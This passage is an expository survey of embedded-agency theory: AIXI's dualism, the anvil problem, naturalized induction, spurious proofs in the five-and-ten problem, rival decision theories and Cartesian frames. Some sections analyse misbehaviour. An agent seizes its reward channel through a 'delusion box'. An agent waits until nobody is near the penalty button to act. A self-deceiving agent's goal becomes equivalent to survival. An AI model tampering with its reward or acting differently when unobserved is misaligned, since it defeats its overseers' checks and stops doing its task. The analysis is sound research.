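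Because AIXI is this general, no computer can run it. Some programs run forever without producing another observation, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so no algorithm can calculate W exactly. Every environment in the sum is computable and AIXI is not, so no environment in the sum can contain AIXI. Engineers can only build approximations, such as AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Unlike AIXI, an approximation would run on a physical computer, which a falling object could damage.

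### Can the world change how the agent reasons?

Yudkowsky's anvil and mushroom examples violate the boundary in different ways. The anvil removes the agent, while the mushroom changes the rule by which the agent acts on the observations it still receives.

AIXI's equation takes a maximum at every later step, which assumes that an unimpaired AIXI will be there to choose, with its full history in memory. A program in the sum can predict that the camera will go dark after an anvil falls on AIXI's computer, but not that the maximizing will stop, because the maximizing isn't in the program. An agent built this way might therefore drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

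The heating robot can make a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the window is closed and the robot is planning for today and tomorrow. Only tomorrow's warmth counts towards the score, and each day of heating lowers the score by 0.1. Under the boundary model, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 if the robot heats only tomorrow and 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 if it heats on both days. Skipping today's heating is therefore the better plan according to that model.

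But the robot's controller is in the room too. Suppose that after a day without heating, it has a 0.5 chance of freezing overnight, which would leave the robot unable to act tomorrow. The room would then become warm with probability 0.4, as it does after "do nothing". Skipping is really worth

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.625,

so the robot should heat today. Every number in its table for the room was correct. Its mistake was to assume that it would be there tomorrow to carry out the second half of the plan. An engineer can look for this failure in the robot's log, where it appears as days on which the robot did something other than what its policy prescribes for that history, or did nothing at all.

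An agent's computation can also affect the world other than through its actions. In Soares's "Heating Up game", an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can try to crack the box and take all ten, which requires a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Suppose one agent takes a single prize immediately and another tries to do the same after a day of hard calculation. Their actions are the same, so a boundary model predicts the same result for both, but the second agent gets nothing because it overheated.

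A reader of the blog post that accompanied the paper, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), asked why the agent couldn't observe its own heat through a sensor. A sensor would let the agent learn that it was overheating, but the agent would also need a way to think less. A designer could move the boundary inward by making "stop computing" one of the actions, but there is a limit to how far inward the boundary can move.

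### The dispute over the anvil

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that a dualistic agent can't overcome its dualism by learning. In his dialogue, an imaginary defender of AIXI first proposes a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors to the agent. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's reports, but would still treat its future actions as choices made from intact memories. Soares similarly argues that AIXI solves a different problem from the one a physical agent faces.

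The defender then proposes that programmers could train the agent by lowering its reward whenever it approached a cliff. Bensinger objects that the agent would learn what the programmers consider dangerous, so it wouldn't fear a danger they had missed. Small penalties near the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And if the agent noticed that penalties came only when someone's hand was near a button, it might try jumping off the cliff when nobody was there.

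AIXI's defenders answer that an agent can avoid destruction without representing it as destruction, as long as it has a hypothesis in which its actions have no effect after the anvil falls. A program that ignores all later actions is easy to write, so AIXI's sum includes such programs. The heating robot can do the same by adding a hidden cause, "controller frozen", to its model. On a frozen day, every command has the result and cost of "do nothing". The robot then calculates that skipping is worth 0.625, and it heats today.

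Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds another representation of death already present in AIXI. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. If "warm" has probability 0.6 and "cold" has probability 0.3, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, because it can't act again without a new input. They prove that, for an agent maximizing expected reward, dying in this way is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0.

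Whether the agent seeks or avoids death then depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and it can gain more than 0, but seeks certain death if all rewards are negative. If an engineer subtracted 2 from every daily score the heating robot could get, the robot would still rank ordinary plans of equal length in the same order. But an end to its inputs would still count as 0, which would now be the best possible outcome.

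Bensinger replied in the comments on his essay that a program that halts is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a prediction about a world without the agent. The difference matters if the agent is supposed to care about what happens after it is gone. A robot that expects to freeze should shut the window first, because that raises the probability that the room becomes warm from 0.05 to 0.4. If freezing meant a reward of 0 either way, the robot would have no reason to shut the window. The hypothesis of an environment that ignores actions avoids this problem, because the room still exists after the robot freezes.

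The defence works only if the agent also gives such hypotheses enough weight before the anvil falls, and partial damage can supply the evidence. One commenter imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places. Each time someone destroyed one, the agent would lose the ability to see and act there, so it could learn what losing all of them would mean. Engineers could also interfere harmlessly with the agent's processing. If the agent recalculated what it would have chosen and compared that with what its body did, any mismatch would be evidence that physical events can override its commands. It could then infer that an anvil would override them permanently. But if it treated every past action, however odd, as its own free choice, it would learn nothing about its hardware from the interference.

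The argument also depends on which programs are short. Another commenter suggested that a program that exempts the agent's computer from physics would need extra code for the exemption, so AIXI would come to favour programs without one. The first commenter replied that every program in AIXI's sum already has to treat that computer as special, because it has to specify where the actions enter and where the observations come from. Both points are right, but neither establishes how much extra code a program needs for that connection to survive a falling anvil. The amount could also differ between approximations of AIXI.

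Surviving can also mislead an agent. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to two environments that are alike except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at every step. After it survives 20 steps, its probability of being in the deadly one falls to 0.11, even if it is in that environment and the next step is as dangerous as the first. The update is correct by Bayes' rule, but the only decisive evidence for the deadly environment would be the agent's own death, which it can't observe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, on the path it follows, goes to zero even in a computable environment that remains risky. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

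The defence works less well for altered reasoning. Suppose a cold night flips a comparison in the controller's program instead of stopping the controller, so that it picks the action with the lowest expected score. With the window closed, that action is "do nothing", so skipping is again worth 0.625. A dualistic robot has to describe the fault as a change to its commands after it has chosen them. It might suppose, for example, that "heat" and "do nothing" have swapped places. It would then plan to notice the swap tomorrow and command "do nothing" to get heat, so it would value skipping at 0.85. But the faulty controller would have to carry out this plan. The robot could instead suppose that it will do nothing whatever it commands, which gives the right value of 0.625. Both hypotheses fit the first signs of damage, and only a failed attempt at correction can distinguish them. If the fault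 also erases the robot's memory of the attempt, the robot can't learn from it.

Bensinger thinks people have an advantage over AIXI here. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can study its effects on other people or on mice and infer what it would do to their own thinking, because they believe they are the same kind of thing as those subjects. AIXI could predict another brain's behavior equally well, but it couldn't apply the result directly to its own calculations.

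The defence also can't help with a fatal event that comes without warning, has no milder version and has never happened to anyone the agent could observe. Every learner has this problem. One commenter said his children would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents' supervision, and Bensinger agreed that a realistic self-model isn't enough without data. His objection to AIXI concerns errors that come from a biased starting point, which he distinguishes from errors that come from too little data. He also conceded that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI eventually developed a concept of death. The evidence from partial damage makes that plausible for the anvil, at least in terms of behavior, but much less plausible for the mushroom.

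### Can the agent seize its own input channel?

An agent can also lose contact with the world through its ordinary actions. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's input. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program, d, for the box to run. When the world produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives

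o = d(oᵉ).

At first, d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that outputs whatever the agent likes.

This model has no leak, because the box is part of the environment, the agent controls it through actions, and the results come back as observations. But the agent's goal is about the observations it receives, as it was for the robot that wanted a "not cold" reading. The agent can therefore stop doing its job even while the boundary holds.

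A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its input, so it can set the reward to the maximum of 1. Let p be the agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

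p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If the heating robot's reward were its average score of 0.80, this threshold would be about 0.83. If the reward were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.67, because an agent that gets less reward without cheating has less to lose by cheating.

Ring and Orseau compare this reinforcement-learning agent with three others. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its observations, and one tries to gain as much knowledge of its environment as possible. The first two also use the box, and they end up worse informed than the reinforcement-learning agent because they have to replace their observations and can no longer observe the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to fake its reward and can leave the rest of its input intact. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can learn little from the output of a program it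 wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can only stay as it is or change into a "simpleton" that always sets its input to 0. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then gets full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. They present most of their results as informal arguments, not theorems, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for a general AI. Such an agent would resist this kind of self-deception, but it would care about a warm room only as something to learn about.

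Bill Hibbard has proposed a different remedy, which is to define the utility function on the agent's model of its environment instead of on its observations. He argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that this avoids self-delusion. The heating robot would value the warm room that it infers from its readings, so faking a reading would gain it nothing as long as its model included the faking. The method requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that an inaccurate model causes simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as someone trying to dry their hair with a pistol they mistook for a hair dryer. That is true, but a designer would still have to find the part of a learned model that represents a warm room. In the meantime, a second thermometer that the robot can neither reach nor read is a useful check. If the robot's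 own readings improve and the second thermometer's do not, the robot may have found a delusion box.

### Is the true world among the agent's hypotheses?

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds or environments to which it gives probability above zero. The grain of truth condition holds when this class contains the true world. Researchers also call the agent's learning problem "realizable" in this case.

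AIXI's prediction errors are limited if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment a weight above zero. Martin and colleagues use a result of Solomonoff's for an environment that never stops producing output. If the environment's shortest program is K bits long, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K × ln 2 over all time. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693. Because the total is finite, the errors must eventually shrink toward zero. This guarantee doesn't hold if the true environment has a weight of zero.

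Suppose, for example, that the heating robot's only hypotheses are that the window is always open and that it is always closed, when in fact it is open a fifth of the time. The thermometer reads "cold" 42% of the time, but it would do so 90% of the time if the window were always open and 30% if it were always closed. After a hundred typical readings, the robot will be almost certain that the window is always closed, because that hypothesis makes 42% cold readings much more likely than the other does. More data will make it more certain. If the thermometer read "cold" about 64% of the time, the evidence would favour neither hypothesis on average, and the robot's beliefs would swing back and forth between near-certainty in each.

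An engineer can detect the first of these failures by comparing predictions with results. A robot that is certain the window is always closed expects about 300 "cold" readings in every 1,000 but gets about 420, far more than chance would explain. The robot can't conclude that the window is sometimes open, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the robot already has. The failure sometimes does little harm. This robot would always heat and average 0.76 an hour, against 0.80 for the best policy. Without the guarantee, though, the error could be large in other cases.

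An embedded agent is part of the true world, which makes a grain of truth hard to get. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so a process outside the class generates any history that includes AIXI's actions. Approximations can have the same problem. Soares considers a predictor that simulates every program up to a certain length for at most t steps per turn. Simulating two programs for the full t steps takes 2t steps, so a world that contains the predictor must take at least 2t steps per turn. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to any world that contains it. Raising t doesn't help, because the predictor slows down too.

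Soares calls the problem of learning about a world that contains and computes the learner "naturalized induction". Bensinger contrasts it with the "Cartesian" induction of learners such as AIXI. *Naturalized Induction* lists formalizing the anvil problem among its subproblems. Soares identifies three questions that a precise statement of the problem would have to answer:

- **Which worlds should the class include?** Most programs don't contain the learner, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain one. The class also has to include reality, and scientists who once thought that physics was Newtonian would have drawn it too narrowly.
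- **What counts as success?** In Solomonoff's setting, the learner just predicts the next observation. An embedded learner could also build new sensors, or make its surroundings easier to predict.
- **Which worlds should have more weight?** Simple ones, presumably, but "simple" needs a definition for whatever kind of thing the possible worlds turn out to be.

One response is to drop the grain-of-truth assumption and look for guarantees that don't need it. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that she and her colleagues developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism for learners whose environment may lie outside their hypothesis class. She had connected this problem with embedded agency in an earlier AXRP interview (2021). Another response is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it includes worlds that contain the agent.

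### Is there only one copy of the agent's output?

A boundary model also assumes that the agent's output enters the world in one place. Suppose the same heating program runs in two rooms that share a fuse, which blows if both heaters are on. When the two thermometers agree, both copies of the program choose the same action. If each copy models the other as part of its environment, with a fixed probability of heating, its model will include cases where it heats and the other doesn't, although this never happens when their readings match. To check the assumption, an engineer has to find out where else the program runs, including in backups and test simulations, and whether anyone else can predict what it will do.

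## Evaluating actions when the agent can predict itself

After a "cold" reading, the heating robot compares three numbers: 0.25 for doing nothing, 0.66 for heating, and 0.75 for shutting the window and heating. It will take only one of these actions, so two of the numbers are for actions it won't take. An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took an action it might not take. The robot can calculate its counterfactuals from the table because it is behind a Cartesian boundary, where the environment is a function that accepts any action as input. An embedded agent like Emmy has no such function, because its choice is a fact about its world.

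### Dividing by zero

Suppose the robot's model of the world includes the robot's own program. The program involves no randomness, so the robot can work out that after "cold" it will shut the window and heat. It therefore gives "heat" a probability of 0. If it now asks how likely a warm room is given "heat", the definition of conditional probability yields

P(warm | heat) = P(warm and heat) / P(heat) = 0 / 0,

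which has no value. The robot chose its action by comparing it with the others, but once it knows its choice it can no longer make the comparison.

Because a standard Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, one that knows its own source code also knows what it will choose. Demski and Garrabrant add that more realistic agents may still predict their own actions and face the same problem.

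### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons with proofs instead of probabilities never has to divide by zero, but it can go wrong in a stranger way. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent, A, and its universe, U, as two short programs:

```
A:
1  For a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
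   "if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y"
2  If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5
3  Otherwise, return 10

U:
1  If A returns 10, return 10
2  If A returns 5, return 5
```

A standard programming trick lets each program refer to the other's code and to its own. Line 1 of the agent searches for proofs about what each bill is worth, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible values. Line 2 takes the $5 if the agent has proved that the $5 is worth more, and line 3 takes the $10 by default. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent always finds a proof that favours the $5.

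The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. People generally assume that whatever they can prove is true, but a consistent system of this kind can't prove this about itself in general. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove.

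Now let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent's search finds a proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so line 2 of the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
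5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself, because the first four steps rely only on the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove from the universe's code that if it returns 10, the universe returns 10. Both sentences are true because the agent does not return 10. The mistake is in line 2, which predicts what the $10 would bring from a sentence that is true only because its condition is false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

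Experience doesn't correct the error, because the agent expects $5, gets $5, and never takes the $10, so it never sees that it was wrong. Thinking for longer only makes it more likely to find the spurious proof. Similarly, if the heating robot believed that shutting the window always breaks the heater, it would never shut the window and would never find out that it was wrong.

An agent could instead look for any proof of what the two bills are worth and take the better one. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that this can fail if the universe runs a long calculation before paying out the larger sum. The genuine proof then has to follow that calculation, while the spurious one can skip it and stays about the same length. An agent that starts with shorter proofs may therefore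 find the spurious one first.

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will earn at least $7 avoids this problem, because it only needs a proof about the action it actually takes. If it had a proof that taking the $5 bill would earn $7, it would take the bill and get $5, so a system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof. But someone has to choose the $7 in advance. An agent that instead keeps a fallback action and looks for a better one has to compare actions again, and the problem returns.

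Agents that don't search for mathematical proofs may have a similar problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about sentences that refer to its own beliefs.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A second problem arises when something else in the world reasons as the agent does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

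| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Evidential decision theory tells the agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Let q be the probability that the twin makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

defect: 1q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q.

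Cooperating is better when 3q is greater than 4 − 3q, or when q is above 2/3. For an exact copy, q is 1, and the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The agent's move can't affect the other room, so the twin cooperates with some fixed probability, c, whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are then

cooperate: 3c

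defect: 4c + 1(1 − c) = 3c + 1.

Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of c, even if the agent knows that its twin is a perfect copy.

The two calculations differ because, when imagining a different move, the evidential agent holds fixed how often the two moves match, while the causal agent holds fixed what the twin does. This difference doesn't depend on the twin being an exact copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI system whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. With the payoffs above, the system would expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting if it reasoned evidentially.

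The disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundary. If it goes around one body, the twin is part of the environment, and the agent's choice controls one output. If it goes around the program that both bodies run, the choice controls the output in both rooms. Demski and Garrabrant accept that either answer can seem right, depending on how the agent draws the boundary around itself. They also mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has less control over things that resemble it less, though nobody has a general way to calculate how much less.

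Programs that are not copies can sometimes coordinate by reading each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would then make both cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also leads an agent to take the $5, therefore implies that such a proof exists, so both programs reach the better outcome. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops this strategy into a form of cooperation that other programs can't easily exploit.

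### Exploring at random

An agent can learn what an action does by occasionally taking it. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability, ε, so it eventually discovers what the $10 bill is worth. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do next.

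Exploration sometimes requires the agent to do things it has good reason to avoid. It also reveals only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might benefit the applicant because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But an applicant who concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and made it a policy, wouldn't get the job.

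The same thing happens to the twins. Suppose both normally cooperate, and each explores at random times, independently of the other. When one explores by defecting, the other is almost certainly cooperating, so the defector gets 4. Each twin's records then show 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so both learn to defect and get 1 each. Further exploration won't restore cooperation, because a twin that explores by cooperating now gets 0.

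### Staying uncertain about the next action

An agent can also avoid dividing by zero if it never becomes certain of its action before taking it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty" in their embedded agents, which predict their own actions as well as their observations. This means that the agent's model gives every possible history and action a probability above zero. An agent meets this requirement if it considers it possible that it lives in a universe where everything happens at random.

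This makes every conditional probability well defined, but some may not be sensible. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it would then need a $1,000 check-up. If the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit it. It therefore expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so it takes the $1. Its prediction is accurate, because it takes the $100 only when a ray hits it.

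Meulemans and colleagues' random universe could cause a similar problem. If the agent takes a certain action in none of the other universes it considers, conditioning on that action makes it certain that it is in the random universe. It would then estimate the action's value based only on what happens there.

Agents that search for proofs can use a stricter version, which Fallenstein credits to Vladimir Slepnev under the name "playing chicken". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a willingness to defy any such proof. This rule blocks the second step of the five-and-ten argument, because the agent can no longer prove that a proof of P would lead it to take the $5. For all it can prove, it might first find a proof that it won't take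 the $10, and therefore take the $10. If the agent's proof system is sound, it will never find such a proof, because its response would make the proof's conclusion false. But the rule has to cover disastrous actions too, so an unsound system could be dangerous.

### Intervening as if from outside

A causal agent evaluates each action by intervening on it in its model, as with do(a). In the five-and-ten problem, the agent sets A's output to 10, traces the universe's code and calculates a result of 10. It also takes the $100, because choosing to take it doesn't cause a cosmic ray. Soares and Fallenstein call causal decision theory the modern academic standard.

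The first problem with this approach is that the model needs a variable for "the agent's action". A detailed physical model contains only transistors, so someone has to decide which of their states count as the action. This decision brings back the Cartesian boundary, and it is harder to make if the agent runs on several machines. Treating the action as a single variable also discards information about the computation behind it, such as how much heat that computation produces.

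The second drawback is that the agent imagines situations that can't occur, such as one in which it defects while its exact copy cooperates. For example, suppose the two heating robots that share a fuse both read "cold", and each can either do nothing or shut its window and heat. If one robot heats alone, its action is worth 0.75. If both heat, the fuse blows, and the action is worth only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Doing nothing is worth 0.25 whether or not the other robot heats.

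A causal robot that expects the other to heat will do nothing. But the other robot is its copy, so it should now expect that robot to do nothing too, and then heating is better. It can repeat this reasoning forever. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same instability in a story about a man who flees to Aleppo to escape Death and finds that Death predicted where he would go.

One fix is for the agent to settle on a probability at which it has no reason to change its mind. For the robots, this is a 0.91 probability of heating, at which both actions are worth 0.25. If each robot randomizes independently with this probability, it averages 0.25, the same as it would get by doing nothing.

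Many causal decision theorists accept that the twins should defect. Defecting earns each twin more whatever the other does, and these theorists think a rational agent can do badly in a situation that rewards a different kind of agent. Soares and Fallenstein reply that an agent following causal decision theory wouldn't always endorse the theory's advice. Shortly before being copied, it would choose to rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, because that would earn 3 instead of 1. After the copying, it would refuse the same change. Some causal theorists accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

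### Choosing for every copy at once

A designer who writes one program for both heating robots can choose how both will behave. Suppose the program shuts the window and heats with probability r, and each robot draws its own random number. Each then expects

0.25 + 0.5r − 0.55r².

Each robot's average is highest, at 0.36, when r is about 0.45. The robots do better than they would with causal reasoning because the designer considers that changing r changes it for both of them.

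Functional decision theory tells the agent itself to reason in this way. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be running in several places. With V for the value of the outcome and x for what the agent has observed, the two theories choose the action a that maximizes

causal: E[V | do(action = a), x]

functional: E[V | do(F(x) = a)],

where F is the agent's decision function. When a functional agent imagines defecting, it imagines F returning "defect" in both rooms, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

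Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies the same idea to whole policies. The agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it observed anything. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing the card costs 25 cents, so an updateless Alice hides even a low card.

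The main problem with both theories is that they require the agent to reason about what would follow from a logical impossibility. If a function returns "cooperate" for a given input, it can't also return "defect" for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and that working out which things depend on the agent's function may be their theory's largest open problem. For example, an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm written in another programming language. Schwarz asks why the agent must suppose something impossible, when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses "defect", which is an ordinary possibility.

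Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version that doesn't have to locate the copies. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to one of them. This solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent first looks for an action that yields $10, and no sound system can prove that taking the $5 yields $10, because the agent would then take the $5 and get only $5. But no computer can always determine whether a proof exists, and the method doesn't work when outcomes are random.

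The agent can also lose to a simpler opponent. Suppose a person and this agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each gets their own number in dollars if the total is at most 10, and otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows only that the agent predicts well can write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

Another difficulty with updateless decision theory is that the agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation the agent might face, which an embedded agent can't do because it is much smaller than its world.

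### When a correlation should count

Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend cooperating with an exact twin, but they disagree about other correlations. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI system that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly learns whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. The system knows all this.

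When the demand arrives, an evidential agent pays, because paying would mean there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a loss of $150 million. But paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. Causal and functional agents both refuse. Agents that refuse lose $0.6 million on average, compared with about $100.2 million for those that pay.

Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless base their agents on evidential decision theory, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also argue that it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. They leave functional decision theory aside because it is hard to formalize in their framework.

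The twins' 2/3 threshold raises the same question. Suppose the agent's opponent isn't a copy, but the two agents' moves match 80% of the time. An evidential agent cooperates, because it expects a payoff of 2.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting. A causal agent defects. A functional agent first has to know why the moves match. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats an 80% correlation as partial control over the opponent's move, but notes that a functional agent stops cooperating with an opponent that doesn't share its decision function. If the moves matched because of a shared habit that neither agent's reasoning affected, a functional agent would defect. In practice, an agent may know how often the moves match without knowing why.

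It is also possible that no counterfactuals are objectively correct. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of what is needed to define the counterfactuals. But they don't think this removes the puzzle, because people do make decisions. Someone sure to take the $10 may be able to imagine taking the $5 only by supposing they have gone blind. That absurd picture does no harm, because it still makes the $5 look worse. A formal agent can have an equally absurd picture of taking the $10, and nobody has found a general rule that prevents this.

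## Deriving inputs and outputs from what the agent can choose

Decision theorists mostly study how an agent should choose once someone has split the world into the agent and everything else. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) studied the split itself. He started from a set of possible worlds and treated the boundary as one of many ways to divide responsibility for which world comes about. A theorist using his definition derives inputs and outputs from what the agent can choose, rather than assuming them at the start.

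### A table of worlds

Let W be a set of possible worlds, each a complete history of whatever the modeller wants to describe. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·), where · : A × E → W.

A is the agent's set of options and E is the environment's. The function · takes one option from each set and gives the resulting world, written a · e. If both sets are finite, the frame can be written as a table with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and a world in every cell.

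This looks like the payoff table for the twin prisoner's dilemma, but the cells contain worlds instead of payoffs. A frame contains no goals or probabilities. An "option" is broader than an action because it covers everything about how the agent will behave, so each of the heating robot's nine policies would be one option. The environment's options are the ways everything else could be.

Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) renames them Cartesian frames to reflect a new interpretation, in which they describe agents.

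### An umbrella in three frames

Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. The table labels the four possible worlds by umbrella (u) or none (n) and rain (r) or sun (s). We call this the blind frame.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

A property of the world is a set S of worlds, namely those in which the property holds. "The agent carries an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. Garrabrant defines four things an agent can do with a property:

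- S is **ensurable** if some row lies entirely inside S. By taking that option, the agent makes S true whatever the environment does.
- S is **preventable** if some row lies entirely outside S.
- S is **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is **observable** if the agent can make its behavior depend on S in every possible way. For any two options a₀ and a₁, there must be an option a that gives the same world as a₀ whenever a's result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't.

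In the blind frame, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, because every world in the top row is in {ur, us} and none in the bottom row is. It can ensure {ur, us, nr}, "there is an umbrella or rain", but can't prevent it, because both rows contain at least one of those worlds. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

The agent also can't observe rain. To do so, it would need an option that leads to ur in the rain and ns in the sun, but no row contains both. It can observe only the trivial properties, which hold in every world or in none.

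Now let the agent see the weather before it decides. This adds two rows, and the result is the sighted frame.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

For any two rows, some row now has the rain cell of one and the sun cell of the other, so rain is observable. The agent has also gained control of {ur, ns}, the property that its umbrella matches the weather, and of the opposite property, {nr, us}, because it can now ensure or prevent either one.

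*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* doesn't favour either pair of rows as the basic actions. The more natural choice is "umbrella" and "no umbrella", with the other two rows as policies built from them. But "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" can equally be basic, and always carrying an umbrella is then the conditional policy of matching in the rain and mismatching in the sun.

For the third frame, suppose a meteor might hit the earth before the agent exists. This adds one world, m, and one column.

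| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us | m |
| No umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns | m |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us | m |

Every row contains m, so the agent can't prevent any property that holds in m or ensure any property that doesn't. It therefore controls no property, but it can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, the agent carries an umbrella".

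A column with the same world in every row represents a situation where the agent's choice makes no difference, possibly because there is no agent. In a frame, the hypothesis AIXI's defenders proposed for the anvil is just another column of this kind.

The drawback is that even a tiny chance of a meteor removes all of the agent's control, just as a large one would. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions the alternative of counting ensurable properties as outputs, which would give this agent some outputs. It keeps the stricter definition partly because a modeller can assume there is no meteor and look at what the agent controls in the remaining columns.

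### Why control excludes observation

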